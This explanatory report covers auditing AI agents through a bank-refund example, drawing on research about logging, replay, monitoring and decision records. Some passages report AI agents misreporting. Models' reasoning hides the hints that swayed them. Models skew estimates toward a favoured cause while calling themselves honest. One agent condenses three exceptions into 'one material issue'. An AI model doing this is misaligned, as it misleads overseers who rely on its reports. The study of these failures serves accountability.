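Having all the fields also doesn't guarantee a useful verdict. The framework covers only *structural policies*, which software can check mechanically, so it excludes a standard such as "refund when the evidence is adequate". The verdict also covers only compliance with stated policies. If the bank had only the limit rule and the lookup rule, an auditor with a flawless record of run B would have to report that the agent complied with both. The auditor might well notice the empty reply and recommend a new rule, but would then be criticizing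 the policy rather than reporting a violation.

Nian and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a violation, whereas the PCAOB ordinarily counts it as a departure from the control. The PCAOB's approach puts more pressure on the firm, but the three-way verdict is more informative, because a bank needs to fix its logging if 40% of its refunds are undecidable and its agent if 40% are in violation.

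### Before, during and after a run

*Auditable Agents* divides the ways of meeting the five conditions into three stages, called detect, enforce and recover. The first name is confusing because it refers to inspecting code and settings before anyone deploys the agent, whereas auditors use "detective" for controls that come after the action.

An inspection before deployment could reveal that the refund tool doesn't log its outputs, while that is still easy to fix, but not what the agent will do. As evidence that such gaps are common, the paper cites a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This count needs some caution because the findings are about security, which the paper uses as a proxy for auditability, and because in the paper's scan of another platform, a later version of the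 same scanner classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

Software such as the bank's gateway enforces policies during the run and can both prevent harm and create evidence. In tests, one such system, Aegis, blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, adding only milliseconds of delay. It recorded which component made each call, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

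During recovery, after the run, an auditor makes the final decision about what happened and who was responsible. The auditor can combine evidence from several systems and consider consequences that nobody knew about during the run, but can't add a missing field if the information left no trace anywhere. Signing a log afterwards also can't show whether someone altered it before the signature.

No stage can replace the other two, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time. There is no behaviour to examine until the agent runs, and anything the log omitted can't be captured afterwards. Enforcement comes closest to being enough by itself, but a firm would still need someone to investigate when an allowed action turned out badly or the evidence was spread across several companies. The same research group built the tools behind all three sets of evidence, so independent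 tests would strengthen the case.

### Recovering from a missing log

Logs can become separated from the work they describe. If someone pastes an agent's output into an email, for instance, the record of which agent wrote it usually doesn't go with it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could work from the text alone. *Auditable Agents* uses this experiment as its evidence on recovery.

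The method gives each agent a secret key. Whenever the agent's model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), software slightly shifts the odds in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a 64-token window along the finished text, scores how well each agent's pattern fits, and marks the points where the best fit changes from one agent to another. In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent.

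Finding the agent at fault was harder. The researchers used Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The researchers replaced every agent's name with "Agent". A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to identify the agent at fault by reading the whole transcript at once, going through it step by step, or narrowing it down by binary search. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model was right.

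| Procedure | No signal, names kept | No signal, names removed | Signal, names kept | Signal, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.33 | 4.17 | 54.16 | 24.45 |
| Step by step | 35.20 | 0.00 | 33.13 | 21.51 |
| Binary search | 44.13 | 0.00 | 42.71 | 21.98 |

Removing the agents' names reduced accuracy to 21.51–24.45% with the embedded signal, between 45% and 65% of what it had been, and to almost nothing without it. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because without the signal a model has almost no way to identify the right agent when they all have the same name. Even with the signal, the model identified the wrong agent more than three times in four. Small differences in these results also deserve little weight. Scrambling the boundaries between turns instead of removing names raised the accuracy of the step-by-step procedure with the signal from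 33.13% to 37.00%, which is hard to explain except as noise.

Some of the difficulty remains even when the record is complete. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave various methods the finished traces of 126 failed runs from the same collection. The methods identified the failing step in 4.8–45.2% of runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. *CatchBench* points out that a low score alone can't show whether the record contained too little information or the method was too weak. A firm that fails to explain an incident faces the same uncertainty, and buying a better analysis tool will help only if the method was too weak.

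The recovery method is also only partly an after-the-fact check, because the agents must embed the signal as they write. It depends on their cooperation, and heavier rewriting weakens the signal. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text reduced token accuracy by 5.6 points. At the bank, the method could help establish which of several agents wrote a refund note, but not what the merchant lookup had returned.

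### Liability and regulation

Economists have studied a similar choice in law. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares regulating a risky activity in advance with making people pay for the harm they cause. Four factors determine which works better.

One factor is knowledge. A regulator who understands an activity less well than the firms engaged in it will tend to require the wrong precautions, while liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firms. Two other factors weaken liability. Those responsible may be unable to pay for all the harm, and they may never be sued. Suppose a software vendor's agent could cause $1 million of harm, the vendor has only $100,000, and there is a 50% chance that anyone sues. If the harm occurs, the vendor's expected payment is $50,000, or 5% of the harm, so it has far too little reason to be careful. The last factor is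 administrative cost, which often favours liability because courts act only when harm occurs, while regulators must supervise everyone.

Shavell concludes that societies have broadly made sensible choices, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, the bank could rely more on later review for small refunds than for transfers of customer data, where one mistake might cause more harm than the bank could compensate for.

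The comparison with a bank's controls is loose because an agent doesn't pay damages, so any incentive has to work through the people who build and supervise it. The four factors still apply fairly well. A reviewer with the whole file may know more about a dispute than the person who wrote the policy a year earlier, and reading 100 files takes much less work than approving 10,000 refunds. But a sample of 100 leaves 99% of refunds unexamined, which is similar to a low chance of being sued.

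In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also treat the two as complements, but for a different reason: negligence suits alone are inefficient under uncertainty, and advance regulation can correct this. When the two are combined, the safety standard should be lower than if regulation were used alone. For the bank, this suggests that a dependable review afterwards could justify a somewhat looser limit beforehand.

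Legal scholars disagree about whether the law on AI should emphasize rules set in advance or responsibility after harm occurs. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports arguments for acting in advance, including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski's view that regulation allows a collective approach to design and may prevent harm instead of merely compensating for it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance rules can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, and that scholars have neglected responsibility and compensation afterwards. Both can be right on Shavell's analysis, since the case for regulation is strongest where the regulator can foresee the harm.

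### Whether continuous monitoring removes the delay

One objection is that software can now check every action within seconds, without sampling or waiting until the end of the month, so the main weaknesses of checking afterwards would seem to disappear.

Continuous monitoring helps a great deal with repeated mistakes. If a monitor catches the first refund that rests on an empty lookup, the bank can suspend the agent before it issues the other 99. Monitoring can also begin before a run has finished. *CatchBench* measures how well methods separate failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On 376 software-engineering runs, the best method averaged 0.818 with partial traces, and the best score with complete traces was 0.850. On 660 runs from another benchmark, tau-bench, the best scores were 0.645 with partial traces and 0.665 with complete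 ones. Waiting for the end of the run therefore added little, although the tau-bench scores were poor in both cases.

Detecting an action quickly doesn't make it reversible. The bank may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but if an agent emails a customer's records to a stranger, an alert one second later can only help limit the consequences. The bank could hold every email until the monitor had checked it, but the monitor would then be a preventive control, and somebody would have to decide in advance what it should block.

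Checking faster does not make up for a field missing from the log. Monitoring can bring the audit detection latency close to zero for the limit rule. For the confirmation rule, the latency is undefined, because the violation can't be detected from a log that lacks the lookup outputs. A monitor that receives only amounts and postings would still pass the refund in run B, but within a second instead of at the end of the month.

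## Why neither shows the state behind a choice made mid-run

The bank could have exposed the refund in run B by writing the confirmation rule or logging the lookup's output, but either step would have closed only that one gap. A more general argument is that policies and after-the-fact controls, as firms usually build them, don't show why an agent made a choice.

### The argument in four premises

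1. Judging a discretionary choice, meaning one that the rules leave to the agent, requires knowing what the choice rested on.
2. A policy fixes which actions an agent may take, and many different decision states fit the same permitted action.
3. An after-the-fact control has only the outcome and whatever somebody logged, so runs with different decision states can look alike.
4. A decision state is temporary, and nobody can reliably rebuild it later unless something captured it during the run.

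If all four hold, a firm that has only policies and after-the-fact checks can't properly judge its agents' discretionary choices, however strict the policies or frequent the checks.

**Premise 1.** The bank pays $450 in both runs, so anyone who calls the refund in run A sound and the one in run B unsound is judging the grounds for the refund, not the action. Some questions, such as whether $450 exceeds $500, can be settled by arithmetic without examining the grounds. The premise applies only where the rules leave something to judgement, but those cases are much of the reason for using an agent.

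The limit rule and the lookup rule let the agent pay $450 once it has queried the merchant. The engine permits the payment whether the agent makes it because the merchant confirmed non-delivery, because the lookup came back empty, because it misread "delivered" as "undelivered", or because the complaint contained a hidden instruction to refund.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports a similar experiment. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same invented trade record, which had a negative price, three times. It decided to quarantine the record each time. In one run it consulted earlier fixes twice and called a tool that refers the case to a person. In the other two it consulted earlier fixes three times and never called that tool.

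**Premise 3.** Khatchadourian writes a run as a list of tool calls, each with a tool name t, its arguments a and its result r:

τ = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

The recorder keeps R = C(τ), where C stands for whatever the recorder captures. If C gives the same record for two runs, a reviewer who has only the records can't tell the runs apart. The bank's two refunds look alike until the record includes results:

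| What the reviewer compares | Run A | Run B | Does it separate the runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refund $450 | Refund $450 | No |
| Tools, in order | Merchant lookup, refund | Merchant lookup, refund | No |
| Tools and their inputs | An order number, then $450 to a card | Another order number, then $450 to another card | Only as two different customers |
| Tools, inputs and results | Merchant confirms non-delivery | Empty result | Yes |

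Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields makes the same point for policies: a rule that depends on the result is undecidable without it.

**Premise 4.** The state behind the choice in run B lasted perhaps a minute. Part of it was text the model was working from, which the agent's software may discard when the run ends. Another part was a failed connection to the merchant's system, which may have no record of a request that never arrived.

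Information can also disappear during a run. Bhadane and colleagues describe a commercial property insurance application in which software found three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. The agent summarised them as "one material issue" and recommended accepting the application. A junior underwriter approved it from the summary. If the system had kept only the summary, nobody could have compared it with the three exceptions.

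Other parts of the state may be older than the run. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads a falsified headline on day 1 and stores the belief that a company's outlook is positive. It reads that belief from memory when it buys shares on days 3 and 5. A loss prompts a review on day 9, but a reviewer who had only the market data for day 5 would find nothing wrong.

### Whether anyone needs the grounds

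Courts often hold a firm liable without asking why its employee acted. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, and under strict liability a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the goods in run B did arrive, the bank can return the merchant's $450 without an inquiry. That may be sensible for a small, rare and reversible mistake, because the inquiry could easily cost more than the refund. The bank can also name the manager responsible for the agent without knowing what the agent relied on.

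But paying for a mistake doesn't fix its cause. The lookup tool might return an empty result instead of an error. The agent's instructions might not cover empty results. Or the model might misread an empty result despite clear instructions. Each fault needs a different fix, and if 100 such refunds go out every month, a month spent on the wrong fix costs the bank up to another $45,000.

The bank may also want to recover part of the loss from somebody else. If an outside company runs the lookup service and broke a promise to report failures clearly, the bank has a claim against it, but not if the service reported the failure and the bank's own software dropped the message. Both cases end in the same refund, so the bank can't use the ledger to divide the blame.

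Customers most need reasons when the agent turns them down. A customer who learns that the bank refused a refund because the merchant reported a signature can reply that the signature was forged. If the bank says only that the decision complied with its policy, the customer has nothing to contest. Lenders in the United States already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

A fair objection is that nobody demands a transcript of a human clerk's thoughts, so it would be odd to demand one of an agent's. A clerk who approves a refund leaves no record of what they were thinking, and people's later accounts of their motives can be mistaken or self-serving. Banks have still managed for centuries with case files, signatures and supervision.

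That is a good reason not to demand one, but the premise concerns only what the choice rested on, and good case files do preserve that for human decisions: the merchant's letter, the delivery record, a note of a phone call. As Ren and colleagues put it, somebody other than the decision-maker must be able to trace a financial decision to the evidence available at the time, a standard older than AI agents. A supervisor can also question a clerk the next morning, when the clerk still remembers something of the case, and colleagues know whether the clerk tends to be careless about missing replies. When someone asks an agent about a finished run, the model generates new text, and it has no information about that run unless the software supplies the old record.

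In one respect, the agent is easier to document than a human clerk. Everything it read about the case passed through software, which could have copied it exactly. Nobody can record exactly what a clerk took in from a glance at a screen.

### How far detailed rules and full traces go

A more detailed rule makes each verdict more informative. Under the confirmation rule, the agent's reasons arguably stop mattering. If the merchant has confirmed non-delivery, the refund is justified even if the agent paid it because the customer was polite. The bank has turned a discretionary choice into a mechanical one, which leaves less to judge.

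The confirmation rule permits refunds but doesn't require them, so an agent can refuse a customer after the merchant has confirmed non-delivery without breaking any of the bank's policies. The agent never calls the refund tool, so the gateway has no refund request to log. The policy log therefore contains the least information about customers refused in this way, who have the strongest reason to ask for an explanation.

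Full traces narrow the gap further, but an auditor who can see the empty result in run B still has to infer how the agent interpreted it. The agent might have taken the empty result as confirmation, or ignored the lookup and believed the customer. Those are different faults, and only the description of the example settles which one occurred. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, faced the same difficulty in its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents, in which it inferred what the agents' main motive seemed to be.

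In practice, many traces are far from complete. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of information that a reviewer of a trading agent would want, including time-stamped inputs, the model version, the agent's memory and any human approvals. They checked which of these the published studies recorded. No study recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Studies most often recorded the agent's own stated reasoning and confidence, which Ren and colleagues rank lowest as evidence. These were research systems, and a bank's might record more.

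Khatchadourian's logs show how easily records go wrong, even in a project about replaying agents. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's output, it filled in the last label on the list, "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for the other. The logs don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the agent made. They also list a temperature of zero for requests to Anthropic's models that had left the temperature out. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.) Where decisions varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs, replacing the tools' outputs with empty lists. Khatchadourian discloses all this and recommends that records distinguish missing data from an empty result, which the agent in run B failed to do.

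Premises 2 and 3 therefore hold for the policies and controls that firms usually build, but not for every one they could build. The same is true of checks during the run. Bhadane and colleagues point out that an ordinary approval check judges the case at one moment and doesn't retain the facts, policy and authority behind its verdict. A firm could, however, build a check that does retain them. A trace that contained every input, tool result, memory entry and version number would itself be a decision record.

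### Whether the bank could run the case again

If the bank kept the complaint and the agent's instructions, it could run the agent on them again. With many ordinary programs, this would reproduce the original run. Language models reproduce their outputs less reliably, even at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks the token it ranks highest.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

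The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. This affects a model's answer in several steps:

1. The server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is.
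2. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers.
3. The different order slightly changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change can reverse their ranking.
5. The model continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

An answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment, which a customer cannot look up later. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also matter. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can change everything that follows.

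Thinking Machines Lab fixed this problem by rewriting the arithmetic so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, open-source software for running models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a model also replays exactly when it runs locally, handles one request at a time and starts its random choices from a fixed number. A bank could therefore have exact replay if it runs its own model. If it rents one, it depends on the provider, and customers may be unable to set the temperature on some leading models.

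Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because the result of each step feeds into the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times in each of 12 set-ups. One agent at temperature zero solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Another, at its recommended temperature, solved 52.9% of the problems in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. On more than a third of the problems, this second agent's result could depend on which attempt somebody looked at.

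Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models office tasks such as scheduling meetings. The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same request, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 on average, while the details the agents filled in scored 0.69. When the instructions were vague, the score for details fell to 0.52. Variation in the details didn't predict failure, and some of it was as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice". At the bank, however, the details include the amount and the card.

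Khatchadourian repeatedly ran two synthetic financial tasks, sorting alerts about suspicious transactions and handling faulty data. For some of the set-ups, the table gives the share of cases in which every run agreed.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision every time | Same tools in the same order every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transaction alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transaction alerts | 8 | 86% | 92% |
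| Claude Sonnet 4, transaction alerts | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, faulty data | 3 | 64% | 20% |

These rows are hard to compare because they cover different numbers of runs. An agent that picks one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would make the same decision in all of three runs 73% of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43% of the time. Qwen's perfect score over eight runs is therefore stronger evidence of consistency than a perfect score over three. The Claude Sonnet 4 result on faulty data matters more for the argument. A rerun that reaches the original decision may have reached it in a different way, so it's weak evidence of what the original run relied on.

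Some agents are more consistent from run to run. *ContractBench* (2026) fixed the model versions, set the temperature to zero and replaced the real clock with a simulated one. On 25 of its 33 tasks, the results were essentially the same across three runs. Most of the variation came from the other eight, where agents worked under tight time or rate limits. This is mildly discouraging for the bank, because a timeout caused run B to go wrong.

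Even a perfectly repeatable model wouldn't reproduce run B unless the lookup failed again. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and may get new replies, from a controlled replay with frozen replies. Suppose the bank does a live rerun a month later, when the merchant's system is working. The agent queries it, receives confirmation of non-delivery and refunds $450. The rerun of run B would look exactly like run A, and the bank might conclude that the agent's original decision was sound.

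The model may have changed too. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update the models they host, so a firm may no longer be using the version it tested. Without a record of the version, a reviewer can't tell whether a different result comes from an update or from ordinary variation. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agents, calls rerunning a prompt a month later "a new experiment". Once a provider has retired a model, customers can't rerun prompts on it at all.

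Replay becomes dependable when software reuses the original replies from the model and the tools instead of requesting new ones, as *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes. The software must record those replies during the run, so this kind of replay is consistent with premise 4. Live reruns can still help find faults. If the bank recreates the timeout and the agent pays in seven of ten attempts, the bank has found a tendency it needs to fix, but it hasn't established what happened in run B.

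### Whether the agent's reasoning is already the record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text included everything that influenced the choice, a firm could save it as a record. Researchers test whether it does by introducing an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints, such as an expert's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

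Young ran a similar test on 12 newer and older open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied widely by hint, from 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key to 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer. The low rate for earlier answers matters for agents with memory, which may often come across notes on what they decided before.

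The exact rates are uncertain. A second method of judging the same reasoning gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests this may be because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the hosted model had changed since the earlier study.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, together with a clue to the user's own view. The clue appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a tool result. They counted how often the answer followed the user's view without any statement in the reasoning that the model had decided to tailor it. For every model, this happened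 more often when the clue came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. This matters for agents because they get much of their information from tools.

Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the difference for seven models but widened it for four. For some of the seven, the difference narrowed only because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. When the clue came from a tool, access to the models' reasoning didn't detectably change its accuracy.

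The merchant's reply in the refund example is a tool result, so these findings are a bad sign for the bank. They don't apply directly, though, because the clues concerned people's preferences rather than facts about a parcel, and because the researchers wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested commercial models that were current in mid-2026. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In half the trials the two outcomes are the other way round. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when nobody mentions a bet, so an unbiased model should land on the "good" side about half the time. The researchers define bias as

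bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

The models differed in how openly they did this. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause, while Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one example, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing it as honest. The giraffe question is artificial, but an exploratory test in the same paper, closer to banking, found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for similar undisclosed influences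 in decisions about loans, university admissions and job applicants, and found some in the hiring task.

Betley and colleagues measure bias by comparing many runs, and they say this method can't establish whether any particular run was biased. An auditor asking about one refund has a harder problem than they did, and usually less data.

Customers of commercial models may not even get the full reasoning. For models that run only on the provider's servers, Betley and colleagues mostly had to work with summaries. They could compare the two for Claude Opus 4.8, and found almost no admissions of the bet's influence in the full reasoning. The summaries appeared more candid, probably because they sometimes left out claims of honesty and sometimes attributed the estimate to the bet when the original text hadn't. A summary can therefore describe the influence more accurately than the full reasoning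 does, even though it is a less accurate record of what the model wrote. Firms that save only the final answer may lose much more information. In a rough keyword search of Young's results, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers.

Some evidence also favours saving the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without working anything out, so experiments that use such hints may make reasoning look less reliable than it is in long, difficult work. But the paper also cites a finding that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, and a refund may be easy enough for this to happen. Young notes other researchers' argument that reasoning can help people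 catch misconduct even if it doesn't reflect everything the model computes.

Suppose the agent in run B had written, "The merchant confirms non-delivery, so I will refund the customer." If the bank had saved only that sentence, the refund would look as well supported as the one in run A. If it had also saved the empty lookup result, the same sentence would be good evidence of the agent's mistake.

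## Ways to record the decision state while an agent runs

A record of run B should label each entry by its source, so that nobody confuses the agent's sentence about the merchant with the merchant's reply.

### What a refund record needs to hold

The table lists the fields that the bank would need for its two $450 refunds.

| Field | Run A | Run B | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
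| Complaint, as received | Goods never came | Goods never came | Check what the customer claimed |
| Lookup request | Order number | Another order number | Check that the agent asked about the right parcel |
| Lookup status | Completed | Timed out | Tell the runs apart |
| Reply from the merchant's system | "Not delivered" | None | Tell the runs apart |
| Text that reached the model | "Not delivered" | Blank | Find out whether the bank's software lost an error message |
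| Agent's stated reading | Merchant confirms non-delivery | Merchant confirms non-delivery | Compare it with the reply |
| Memory and other documents read | None | None | Rule out older influences |
| Versions of the model, settings, instructions and tool descriptions | Same | Same | Rerun the case, or spot an update |
| Policy in force, and its verdict | Limit rule, permit | Limit rule, permit | Check compliance |
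| Approval by a person | Not required | Not required | Identify who agreed |
| Action | $450 refund | $450 refund | Match it to the ledger |

Apart from the order numbers, the two refunds differ only in the lookup's status, the merchant's reply and the text that reached the model. Saving just those three fields would let the bank tell the runs apart, but it would need others to find the cause. For example, if the model received a clear error and the agent paid anyway, a reviewer would want to check whether the instructions in force covered failed lookups.

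A short record for run B might look like this:

```
{
  "record": "refund-B-3",  "time": "10:04:07",
  "model": "model-x, version 4.1",
  "instructions": "refunds, version 17",
  "policy": { "rule": "limit, revision 4", "verdict": "permit" },
  "facts": [
    { "id": "f1", "source": "customer",
      "text": "The parcel never came" },
    { "id": "f2", "source": "merchant_lookup",
      "status": "timeout", "reply": null, "text_to_model": "" }
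  ],
  "assertions": [
    { "source": "agent", "based_on": "f2",
      "text": "The merchant confirms non-delivery" }
  ],
  "action": { "tool": "issue_refund", "amount": 450 }
}
```

The value `null` means no reply arrived, and the empty quotation marks mean the model received blank text. Together they indicate that the bank's own software turned a failed connection into a blank answer.

The labels "facts" and "assertions" come from Bhadane and colleagues, whose log has a third type, "signals", for scores from software that evaluates the agent. A label shows where an entry came from but doesn't guarantee that the entry is true. Software outside the model should write the facts, because an agent that misread the lookup might also record it as a success.

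There is no agreed format for these records. Sharif (2026) proposes one in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's technical standards body. The draft is Sharif's own proposal, revised in August 2026. The March version requires every record to state one of five outcomes, including "timeout", so the format could distinguish run B from run A. If the lookup tool reported the timeout as a success, though, the outcome field would be the same for both.

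To protect privacy, Sharif's format replaces each tool's reply with a *hash*, a fixed-length value computed from the data. An auditor could still recognise a blank reply, because blank data always has the same hash. But an auditor could not tell from the hash that a reply said "our courier has no record of a signature" unless the bank had kept the original text elsewhere.

### Tying an approval to the facts behind it

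A record can also help decide whether a payment may go ahead. Recall the insurance claim that an agent approves at $4,800, under a $5,000 limit, before a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Bhadane and colleagues' system handles it as follows:

1. An append-only log collects every event in the case, in order. Software can add events but can't change or remove earlier ones.
2. When the agent proposes the $4,800 payment, the controller rebuilds the case from the log, without calling a model or looking anything up elsewhere.
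3. The controller applies the rules and saves the inputs it used as the decision read set. They include the $4,800 estimate, the $5,000 threshold and the rule that gives the agent its authority.
4. The log keeps the agent's approval as a past decision. The controller issues a separate allowance and ties it to the read set.
5. The $7,200 estimate enters the log. Because the loss estimate is in the read set, the controller cancels the allowance and evaluates the payment again. The claim now needs a senior reviewer, so the payment waits.
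6. Just before any payment, the connector, which holds the payment credentials, asks the controller whether the allowance is still current. The system lets no new event into the log between this check and the payment.

If a third estimate brought the loss back to $4,800, the old allowance would stay cancelled and the controller would have to decide again. An event that doesn't affect the read set, such as a change to the claimant's phone number, would leave the allowance in force.

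As the paper acknowledges, a simpler system that compared the claim amount with the threshold just before paying would also catch the increase. The state-bound design is more useful when a new fact doesn't cross a threshold. In the commercial property application, where the agent had summarised three exceptions as one, a senior underwriter later reviews all three and gives a valid approval. An inspector then reports a fourth. The approval is still on file, and the underwriter had the authority to give it, so a check that looked only for a valid approval would let the insurer issue the policy. The read set lets the controller detect that the underwriter approved a case with three exceptions, not four.

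Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 scripted cases that they wrote themselves, 27 with failures and 15 without. The tests used no language model. They compared their controller with one that evaluates each action only once.

| Result | One-time check | State-bound controller |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that later became invalid, and that the controller identified (of 15) | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held in time | 0 | 14 |
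| Affected actions compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Failures caught that were present from the start | 8 | 8 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily (of 15) | 0 | 1 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person (of 43) | 5 | 14 |

The one-time check was certain to score zero on approvals that later became invalid, because the researchers designed it not to re-evaluate them. They acknowledge that a system that reapplied the current policy before each action could detect many of the same changes. Two of the four researchers appear to work for a company in this business, judging by their runctrl.ai addresses.

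The drawbacks are more informative, since the design of the comparison didn't guarantee them. The share of proposals that went to a person almost tripled, from 12% to 33%. Most of the scripted cases contain a failure, so an ordinary workload would probably need fewer referrals. The controller held only one clean case, in which the amount changed but stayed within the same limit. In the compensated case, the facts changed too late for the recheck, after the action had left the system but before it took effect.

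The choice of inputs also affects how much unnecessary work the system does. In five cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change to a case as relevant made 74 re-evaluations and needlessly cancelled five allowances. The version that tracked only the declared inputs did neither. This approach depends on somebody declaring the inputs correctly, because an allowance stays in force after a change to any input that the read set omits.

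The recheck wouldn't have helped with run B, because nothing changed between the decision and the payment. The labelled log might have helped, because it would contain both the assertion that the merchant had confirmed non-delivery and the fact that the lookup had timed out. The controller can refer a case to a person when an assertion contradicts the recorded facts or lacks support, but somebody would still have to supply the rule or evaluator that compares the assertion with the facts.

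Run A could also be wrong. If the merchant's system returns "not delivered" for a parcel that is still in transit, the evidence is still complete, its source is known and the agent's reading agrees with it. Bhadane and colleagues say their layer can establish these three properties, but they concede that it "cannot establish" substantive correctness. That is left to a human reviewer, who may also make a poor decision.

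### Detecting changes to a record

A customer who disputes the bank's account of a refund has little reason to trust a record that the bank could have edited after the complaint. Many systems therefore link their entries in a *hash chain*. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives a typical formula:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i in a standard format, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. In practice, any change to the data changes the hash. Suppose somebody edits the record of run B so that the lookup's status reads "completed". That entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute the next entry's hash. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute that hash and every later one.

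Digital signatures make records harder to falsify. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. Signatures don't stop an operator who controls both the database and the signing key, as Oswal and Cadeddu admit of their own system. Such an operator could rewrite the history and sign it again, and only somebody with an earlier copy could prove it.

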